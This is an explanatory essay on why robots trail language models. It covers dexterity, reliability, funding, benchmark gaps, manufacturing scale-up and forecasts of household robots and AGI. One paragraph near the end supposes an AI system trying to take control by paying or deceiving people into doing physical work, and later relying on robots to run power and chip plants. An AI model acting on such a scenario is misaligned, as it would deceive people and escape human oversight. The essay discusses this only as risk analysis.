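Running robots also benefited from better bodies, including stronger motors and liquid cooling. Hands are harder to improve in the same way. A leg has room for a few large motors, but a hand with human-like fingers needs many small ones, or cables running to motors in the forearm. It has to grip firmly without becoming heavy, and it hits and rubs against things all day. When a hand breaks, as Tesla's often did, the robot can't work or collect data until someone repairs it.

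Most robots also have a poor sense of touch. A person holding a wet plate feels it start to slip and grips harder. A robot that relies on cameras may notice the slip only once the plate has moved, or miss it if its fingers block the view. Generalist says that training data collected by teleoperation also contains slow, awkward movements, partly because operators cannot feel what the robot touches. It first trained its model on data from people using their own hands. After further practice, its robot folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier models.

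Letting a person control a robot can show whether hardware or software is the obstacle to a task. If the person can do the task and the robot's own software cannot, the hardware is good enough for that task. People teleoperate robots through many household chores to make training data, so the hardware cannot be the main obstacle to those chores. Physical Intelligence's robots turned keys and made sandwiches with simple grippers and no force sensors. *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*, an episode of The Investor's Podcast, adds that simpler grippers often outperform hands modelled on human ones.

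Hardware may still limit finer work. Goldberg told A3 that tying a shoe, buttoning a shirt and peeling an orange remain very difficult for robots. If people also fail at these tasks when they control the same robots, better AI alone will not be enough. A new robot hand could then bring sudden progress, as factory-made bodies did for RoboCup teams.

Batteries account for much less of the gap. They limit how long a humanoid can walk around a warehouse, but a fixed arm plugged into the wall can still fail to fold a shirt.

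### Dropped pans and wrong answers

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually costs little if a program can detect it. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 44 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ = 99%

In mathematics, a 10% success rate can be good enough if a reliable checker is available to identify the correct answers. A robot that succeeds in 10% of its attempts to put away a glass bowl would probably break several bowls first, so robots need a high success rate on the first attempt.

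Long runs of success are the best evidence that a robot has reached such a rate. Generalist reports that GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row. By the rule of three, these runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below:

T-shirts: 3 ÷ 86 = 3.5%

Blocks: 3 ÷ 1,800 = 0.17%

If the company picked its best runs, the true failure rates could be higher. Still, 1,800 consecutive successes are much better evidence than a short video. The T-shirt run alone does not prove a 99% success rate.

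Failures do more harm in some physical tasks than in others. Goldberg, who co-founded Ambi Robotics, says its machines drop a package a few times an hour and that people help out when this happens. The machines have sorted over 100 million packages in 22 robot-years, or about one every seven seconds. Three drops an hour would be a failure rate of about 0.6%, which customers evidently accept for parcels. The same rate would be unacceptable for a robot lifting patients. Some wrong answers, such as bad medical advice, are dangerous too, so the difference between physical and mental work is not absolute.

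If this explanation is right, robots should first come into regular use where mistakes do little harm, and their use with parcels and towels fits that prediction well. But the explanation mainly accounts for the long delay between demonstration and deployment. It cannot explain why nobody has demonstrated a robot assembling any LEGO set, since a demonstration requires only one success.

### Where the money went

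Language models have attracted far more money than robots. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The first prizes in DARPA's three driving contests totaled $5 million. Robot companies now raise much larger sums. Skild AI raised $1.4 billion to develop software for many kinds of robot, according to The Robot Report, but that is about a seventh of Anthropic's estimated spending in that one quarter, and Anthropic is only one of several large AI companies.

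More money could buy more robots and demonstrations. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates that running 1,000 robots for a year would be a billion-dollar project. At that price, Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing could pay for about ten of them.

Investors often fund a field because it is already making progress. Language models improved smoothly with more computing power, so each success justified a larger investment. Investment did not make driverless taxis arrive quickly, and Brooks expects much of the current investment in humanoids to disappear without producing useful robots. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* quotes his forecast that in 15 years people will have "mostly conveniently forgotten" today's humanoids.

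The two fields are also becoming less separate. Companies developed general-purpose language models mainly for purposes other than robotics, but by late 2026 some of these models controlled robots better than specialised models did in several tests. Some of the money spent on language models is therefore now helping to improve robots.

### A mathematics test and a clean house

Robots may lag partly because people set them a harder test. An AI that solves a famous problem has to succeed only once, on a question someone has already written down. People expect a household robot to clean different homes every day, safely and at a reasonable speed. A comparable test in mathematics would be to do a mathematician's whole job, including choosing good problems and teaching students.

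Robots can appear to trail AI for mathematics by a little or a lot, depending on the benchmark. One of Ma and colleagues' models succeeded in 92% of attempts on simulated tasks when the test scenes looked like its training scenes. It scored 69% on the same tasks with random clutter and lighting, and 14% on a different benchmark, RoboDojo.

Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* describes an $8,000 robot from Weave Robotics that can fold laundry, as long as the clothes aren't inside out and there are no sheets or blankets.

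People also tend to stop counting physical tasks once machines do them. Industrial robots have performed repetitive movements reliably since the 1960s, and washing machines took over most of the work of laundry long ago. Folding stayed on the list of challenges because machines had not automated it. Counting all the physical work that machines have automated would make the record look much better, as Narayanan's chart would.

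Differences in measurement appear to explain only part of the gap between robots and software. The expert surveys come fairly close to holding both to the same standard, since experts estimated when each task would be feasible. By that standard the gap is smaller, but it remains because the LEGO task is not yet feasible.

### Why running came first

Driving, like running, involves few kinds of contact, because a car is meant to touch only the road. But driverless taxis took 15 years after the desert race to enter public service, while the robots' winning half-marathon time fell by two-thirds in one year.

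| | Running | Driving | Hand work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Feet on mostly known ground | Tyres on roads | Many objects, some of them soft or unfamiliar |
| Main source of practice | Simulation | Driving on real roads, plus simulation | Demonstrations and recordings of people |
| Cost of a failure | Usually a fall | Possibly a death | From a dropped towel to an injury |
| What the main milestone required | One fast run | Years of safe driving | From one success to thousands |

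The need for reliability best explains why self-driving cars took longer to develop than running robots. Waymo had to drive millions of miles to find rare dangers, whereas a robot runner could win with one good race on a closed course. Running records therefore exaggerate how far robots' legs are ahead of their hands. A humanoid that had to run safely through crowded streets every day would probably have taken much longer to develop.

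Physical contact with objects best explains why robots are worse at manipulation than at running, even in single demonstrations. Contact makes simulation less accurate, so developers need real-world data, which is slow to collect. It also requires better fingers and touch sensors. The shortages of data, feedback and suitable hardware therefore partly share a cause, and adding up their effects as if they were independent would overstate the lag.

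Evolution and funding explain the split between legs and hands less well. Running is an older skill than using tools, and the same investors fund companies working on both legs and hands. Differences in measurement explain part of the split, since a robot needs only one good result in a sprint.

The best evidence against this explanation would be a robot that learned to handle unfamiliar soft objects from simulation alone. If a robot learned to do so after watching enough human video, that would show that developers can solve the problem without simulating contact accurately. DYNA-2's sudden success at turning a key hints at this second possibility, but a key is rigid, and the robot needed some training of its own in addition to the video.

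## What the record implies for dates of physically capable AI

Forecasters commonly use a record like this to predict dates in one of three ways. They lengthen new forecasts by as much as old ones overran, extend a measured trend, or name a level of performance that would trigger the next stage and leave the date open. Each method would have failed badly on at least one of the robots described so far.

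### Stretching, extending and waiting

Ten dated robot forecasts give a rough idea of the usual overrun. Their ratios of actual to forecast time are:

- Holson's household challenges: 0.17
- Brooks's taxi service in one city: at most 0.43
- The 2016 survey's 5 km runner: 0.85
- The same survey's LEGO builder: above 1.2
- The same survey's laundry folder: 1.6
- Google's cars: 1.6
- The US Army's unmanned vehicles: above 1.7
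- RoboCup's 20-metre field: 2
- Moravec's garbage robot: above 2.4
- Tesla's million taxis: above 7

The median ratio of actual to forecast wait is between 1.6 and 1.8, whenever the open goals are met. A forecaster who multiplied the 2022 survey's ten-year wait for a champion runner by 1.6 would have expected it in 2038, though a laboratory could almost certainly have built one in 2026. The ratio also depends as much on the forecaster as on the robot. Brooks and Musk made forecasts about much the same technology, but Brooks's ratio is at most 0.43 and Musk's is more than 7.

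Extrapolating past trends has both underestimated and overestimated progress. Sprint times up to 2025 implied that a robot would beat Usain Bolt in about 2042, 16 years later than one did. Waymo's growth up to April 2025 implied more than twice as many rides in early 2026 as it gave. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leading system's odds on those tasks rose 21-fold over the next three months.

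The choice of test matters as much as the choice of period. Ticong reports that the best method averaged 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated benchmark with controlled conditions, when the best full-task score on the BEHAVIOR-1K chores was 12.4%. A forecaster extrapolating from RLBench would have expected physically capable robots much sooner than one using BEHAVIOR-1K.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares trends in mental tasks with one physical trend. For software, mathematics contests and science questions, the length of task (in human working time) that AI could complete half the time was doubling every two to six months. For driving, it used the time between failures of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which was doubling about every 20 months. A tenfold improvement takes 3.3 doublings:

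mental tasks: 3.3 × 2 to 6 months = 7 to 20 months

driving: 3.3 × 20 months = 66 months, or 5.5 years

The self-driving trend is based on data from one company and ends in 2025. METR also warns that benchmarks are cheap to run and score, so AI probably improves faster on them than on real work.

Forecasters can avoid guessing at dates by tying each stage to a performance trigger, as RoboCup's draft roadmap does with its field sizes. This fails if the next stage depends on something other than that performance. A forecaster in 2004 might have expected driverless taxis five years after a robot car crossed the desert. That forecast would have been ten years early, because the taxis needed evidence of safety that no race could supply.

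Forecasters also still have to predict when the trigger will occur. Wang Xingxing, who founded the humanoid maker Unitree, says robotics will have its "ChatGPT moment" when robots can complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings from spoken or written instructions. If they failed in all the other settings, they would complete only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of tasks overall. His dates for this moment have moved a good deal. The first two forecasts below come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, and the third from China Daily (2026), *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs*.

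| When Wang spoke | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Within five years at the latest | By August 2030 |
| August 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest, five or even ten at the slowest | 2028–2036 |
| October 2026 | A year or two | 2027–2028 |

### AI that trains robots

In October, Wang moved his date earlier because of general-purpose AI. He said his biggest mistake had been "not believing in AI enough", and that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-7, might remove the remaining obstacles. China Daily reported that Unitree was already testing GPT-6 on its robots with good results. Wang benefits from excitement about humanoids because he sells them, but he does not simply say what investors want to hear. He gave his much more cautious August forecast the day after Unitree's shares rose 460% in their trading debut.

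OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra for computer work, including 3D modelling. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes the following week. After five iterations, it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. One viral painting is weak evidence that general models can control robots, but robot tests that autumn also support this conclusion. If general models keep improving at spatial reasoning, robots will benefit without anyone first collecting 100,000 years of robot data.

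AI can also do some of roboticists' work. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which two teams of Anthropic staff with no robotics expertise worked with a robot dog. The team that could use Claude got more done and worked faster. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) surveys newer systems in which AI agents write the reward a robot learns from, run the training, and watch videos of the result.

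The strongest evidence comes from *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents ran experiments on physical robot arms. With feedback from people, the agents first built a program to judge each attempt and another to put the objects back. They then worked alone, reading research papers, changing the training code, trying the new controller on the robot and studying the failures. This removes much of the human labour that makes physical practice slow.

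The agents reached 99% success at tasks such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. However, the robot had up to eight retries. Eight independent tries would be enough to reach 99% even if each worked only 45% of the time:

1 − 0.55⁸ = 99.2%

Recovering from mistakes is useful, but this 99% is a much easier standard than succeeding on the first try, and the tasks were narrow. For the pins, the agents had to succeed 50 times in a row, which by the rule of three shows only that the failure rate was below 6%.

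Language models can train walking robots too. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave models four hours, a graphics processor and control over the training set-up. The best models produced competent controllers for a simulated four-legged robot. When the models had to control a simulated humanoid's joints directly, none ever got it up from the floor. Holding it steady in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could issue only one every few seconds.

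### Trials, approval and customers

Xiao and colleagues' results also support people who expect physical constraints to limit the pace of progress. All three coding agents managed to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed on the real robot because friction and the robot's own behaviour varied between trials. Using eight robots instead of one made the task only 2.5 times faster, cutting it from about five hours to two. The robots stood idle while the agents read logs and wrote code, and model use rose faster than the number of robots.

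Ken Goldberg, who did most to publicise the data gap in 2025, co-wrote the paper. This is consistent with his earlier argument that good engineering could close the gap by putting useful robots to work and collecting data from them, because robots that reset their own experiments are an example of such engineering.

A simple limit applies to any speed-up from AI. Suppose a robotics project spends 60% of its time on design, code and analysis, and 40% on physical trials. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take 40% as long:

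1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast

AI can overcome this limit by needing fewer trials or by moving them into simulation. *SEAR* (2026) tests seven language models at improving robots from the robots' own experience. It uses 330 simulated tasks but only five physical ones, which suggests how much easier simulated trials are to run. The disagreement is therefore about how many physical trials AI can replace. It replaced nearly all of them for running, but nobody knows yet how many it can replace for handling soft or unfamiliar objects.

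Even in his cautious August speech, Wang blamed software more than factories. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports him saying that Unitree's robots needed retraining for every new task, were less efficient than people, and could go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters". The newsletter Understanding AI cites robots' struggles with long tasks as a reason to doubt that they will catch up soon. Holson calls two of his newer challenges, taking out the trash and frying an egg, "long horizon", but neither took him more than five minutes, whereas painting a room takes hours.

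Brooks's argument is about the decades he expects between a good laboratory demonstration and wide use, and safety is part of the reason. Suppose an insurer wanted 95% confidence that a household robot seriously injures someone less than once in 1,000 years of use. By the rule of three, its maker would have to show:

3 ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000) = 3,000 robot-years without a serious injury

A trial with 100 robots would take 30 years, while one with 10,000 would take less than four months. A large fleet would collect enough data quickly, but the maker would have to put thousands of robots into homes before anyone knew they were safe. A big software update could also mean starting the trial again. Cruise's history suggests that one bad accident could end such a trial, and AI that does research cannot remove that risk.

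State of AI, which publishes yearly predictions about the industry, reviewed a forecast on humanoids that it had got wrong and found that it had confused whether humanoids would work commercially with whether investors would keep funding them. It now looks for customers who renew after a pilot, and for figures on human intervention, maintenance and the cost of fitting robots into a workplace. Very few companies publish these figures.

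### From 16,000 humanoids to millions

Once a robot passes all these tests, companies still have to manufacture it at scale. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière estimate how long that would take if demand suddenly became almost unlimited.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
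| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 gives about 75 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière don't trust this number, because growth from a tiny base is easy and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

Even current shipments of humanoid robots are uncertain. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports more than 22,000 for the first half of 2026. For the same period, 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. The counts probably differ in what they include as a humanoid. Compared with Epoch AI's total for 2025, the lower figure fits a doubling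 time of six months almost exactly, while the higher one implies less than four. Chen (2026), in *China’s robot rush*, reports that as recently as June, Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast for China to 50,000 for the whole year.

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how fast factories can respond. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, a shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. American synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing to a full industry, even with enormous government funding. A robot that could do most manual work might attract more money than any of these products, though a wartime government can also order car factories to make tanks.

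A new factory takes six to twelve months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Ten million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Most parts are plentiful, and the main exception is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind (planetary) and four of another (cycloidal), so even if every one went into humanoids, world output in early 2026 would allow:

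planetary: 3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

cycloidal: 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Hands with many motors could triple the number of reducers per robot or increase it even more. Suppliers can expand, since reducers don't require the clean rooms that computer chips do. If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that people run the factories, and their estimates exclude the later speedup from robots building robots.

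Other forecasts differ widely. *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (AZoRobotics, 2026) reports a forecast by Berg Insight, a market research firm, that annual shipments will grow from 16,000 in 2025 to 26 million in 2040. That means doubling about every 17 months. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) estimates that industry could reach a billion robots a year within five years of their becoming good enough, mainly by converting car factories.

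Todd assumes that the cost of a robot falls by 20% each time production doubles. If robots start at $100,000 each and production at 10,000 a year, the cost would drop below $10,000 after a little more than ten doublings, when production reaches about 13 million a year. That production rate is near the top of what Denain and Rivière consider possible by 2030. Todd's figure of a billion robots a year is almost 80 times higher, and it depends on the assumption that a car factory's capacity to process material is equivalent to capacity to make robots, including their reducers.

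### A household robot by 2036

These pieces are enough for a worked forecast of how long after December 2026 manufacturers will be making a million household robots a year. Each robot must do ten common chores, such as folding mixed laundry, loading a dishwasher and taking out the trash, in a home it has never seen and on a spoken request. It may be several times slower than a person, but it must finish 99 chores in 100 without help.

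A robot has demonstrated the skill when it completes each of the ten chores at least half the time in unfamiliar homes. This could happen within a year if the pace of autumn 2026 continues. An estimate of two years, the later of Wang's October dates, assumes that progress slows somewhat. An estimate of five years leaves time for chores whose steps nobody has yet combined. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found good evidence that robots could transfer their skills to new homes for only two of six household tasks, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom. No robot had yet taken a trash bag from its bin, closed it and carried it outside.

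Raising the success rate from 50% to 99% means cutting failures from 50% to 1%, which takes 5.6 halvings. Two measured trends suggest how long each halving might take. On XDOF's Ember-0 test, failures by OpenAI's models fell from 80.4% to 58.8% in two months, a rate that would halve them every 4.4 months. Tesla's driving system took about 20 months to halve its failures.

fast: 5.6 × 4.4 months = 2.1 years

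slow: 5.6 × 20 months = 9.4 years

A robot that fails half the time has common faults, and correcting one helps with many chores. A robot that fails 5% of the time has mostly rare faults, as a car does. The middle estimate therefore uses the fast trend until the robot succeeds 90% of the time and the slow one from there:

(2.3 × 4.4 months) + (3.3 × 20 months) = 6.4 years

Reaching 99% success at a single chore is much easier than reaching it at ten chores in unfamiliar homes. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from Dyna Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99% success at the ten chores would take 300 successes in a row, preferably in 300 different homes.

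One year is enough to reach production of a million robots a year if Chinese factories are already making suitable robots and only the software is new. Denain and Rivière allow roughly two years for full-speed growth once the first new factories open. Synthetic rubber took four years, which would be a reasonable estimate for a robot that needs a new kind of hand.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
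| Demonstration in unfamiliar homes | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
| From 50% to 99% success | 2.1 years | 6.4 years | 9.4 years |
| A million robots a year | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Total | 4.1 years | 10.4 years | 18.4 years |
| Date | Early 2031 | 2037 | 2045 |

The date depends most on how quickly failures halve. Going from the fast value to the slow one adds 7.3 years, compared with four for the demonstration and three for production. Playground's faster trend would take the robot from 50% to 99% success in about a year, which shortens the fast total by only one more year.

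The reliability standard matters almost as much. If 90% were enough, the middle date would be late 2031 instead of 2037. Rivière and Denain think a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would already have a large consumer market at around $20,000. If they are right, factories would expand while reliability was still improving, so the two years for production would not be added separately and the middle date would be 2035.

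The three totals need probabilities, or they would be as hard to score as Brooks's list. Reasonable estimates are a 10% chance by early 2031, 50% by 2036 and 85% by 2045, with the remaining 15% covering later dates and the possibility that it never happens. The fast and slow totals are less extreme than they look because the steps are linked. AI good enough to bring an early demonstration would probably also speed up the work on reliability. If the middle total is as optimistic as such forecasts usually are, multiplying it by the median overrun of 1.6 gives 2043.

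### AGI with and without a body

Many headline dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), including the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050, are based on definitions that don't require physical abilities, so they would be the same whether household robots arrived in 2031 or 2045. Other definitions include physical abilities, but the abilities they require vary widely.

| Definition | Does it need a robot? |
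|---|---|
| Better than 90th-percentile professionals in mainly non-physical occupations (Forecasting Research Institute) | No |
| Everyday tasks in a simulated home | Only a virtual one |
| Metaculus's harder question | Yes, for one successful assembly of a model car |
| Machines outdo people at every task (Grace and colleagues) | Yes, for the hardest physical task anyone does |

The simulated home comes from *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025), by researchers at Peking University and elsewhere. They think AGI should combine many abilities in one task, and they modelled their tests on what young children learn to do. A system could pass by understanding objects, space and people, without having to control the force of a real grip.

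Suppose someone gives non-physical AGI an 80% chance by 2036 and the household robot 50%. The chance of having both by then is at most 50%, and if the two were independent it would be:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

They are not independent, since AGI of any kind would presumably help to design robots, so the answer should be closer to 50%. Either way, requiring the robot moves the person's median date from some time before 2036 to 2036 or later, even though their opinion of AI has not changed. Two people who give different AGI dates may therefore disagree only about whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

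A definition may also require a large number of robots. One robot in a laboratory can meet a definition based on ability, but replacing the people who now do physical work would take hundreds of millions. Even at 10 million a year, building 100 million robots would take a decade.

### Jobs, growth and risk

The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, according to METR. AI could do much of a manager's work through a computer, but nurses also have to lift, wash and inject patients. Forecasts of job losses among programmers, accountants or translators therefore don't depend on robots, while forecasts for nurses, plumbers and builders do. Drivers are in between, because self-driving vehicles already exist but their cost, their regulation and where they can drive remain uncertain.

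Manufacturing may gain less from better robots than people assume. Rivière and Denain describe the view that factories have already given their repetitive work to simple machines and left mostly mental tasks to people, so more dexterity would help only a little. The opposing view is that flexible robots would let small firms automate without custom production lines, which they cannot afford. Construction has more to gain, but building sites keep changing, and robots perform worst in changing environments.

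Forecasts of very fast economic growth usually do need robots. The limit on a robotics project with physical trials also applies to a whole economy. Suppose physical work takes half of all working hours, AI does the other half for free, and every product needs both in fixed proportions. Once everyone has moved into physical work, output can rise at most to:

1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times its old level

That would still be an enormous gain, and it could be larger because AI would also find ways to use less labour. But growth that continues for decades at many times today's rate needs machines that can build houses, mines and more machines. Todd estimates that a humanoid could eventually work for less than $1 an hour, which would remove this limit on growth if there were enough robots and they were good enough. AI could speed up its own research with little need for robots, at least until it runs short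 of chips and power stations, because most of that work happens on computers.

Some of the most serious risks from AI don't require robots. Software can attack computer networks, help someone design a weapon or persuade voters. An AI system that tried to take control could also pay people to do physical work for it, or deceive them into doing it. But to operate without people, it would need robots to keep power stations and chip factories running, so the forecast date for that outcome should be no earlier than the forecast date for large numbers of capable robots.

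Physical harm could come much sooner. Berman and colleagues point out that a fixed arm controlled by a language model is already plausible in a laboratory or a small factory, because it does not have to balance and can wait for the model's output. Drones do not need hands, and the world built about 16 million drones in 2025. According to Denain and Rivière, workshops without proper factories increased their output of small piloted drones to more than 2 million a year after the invasion of Ukraine.
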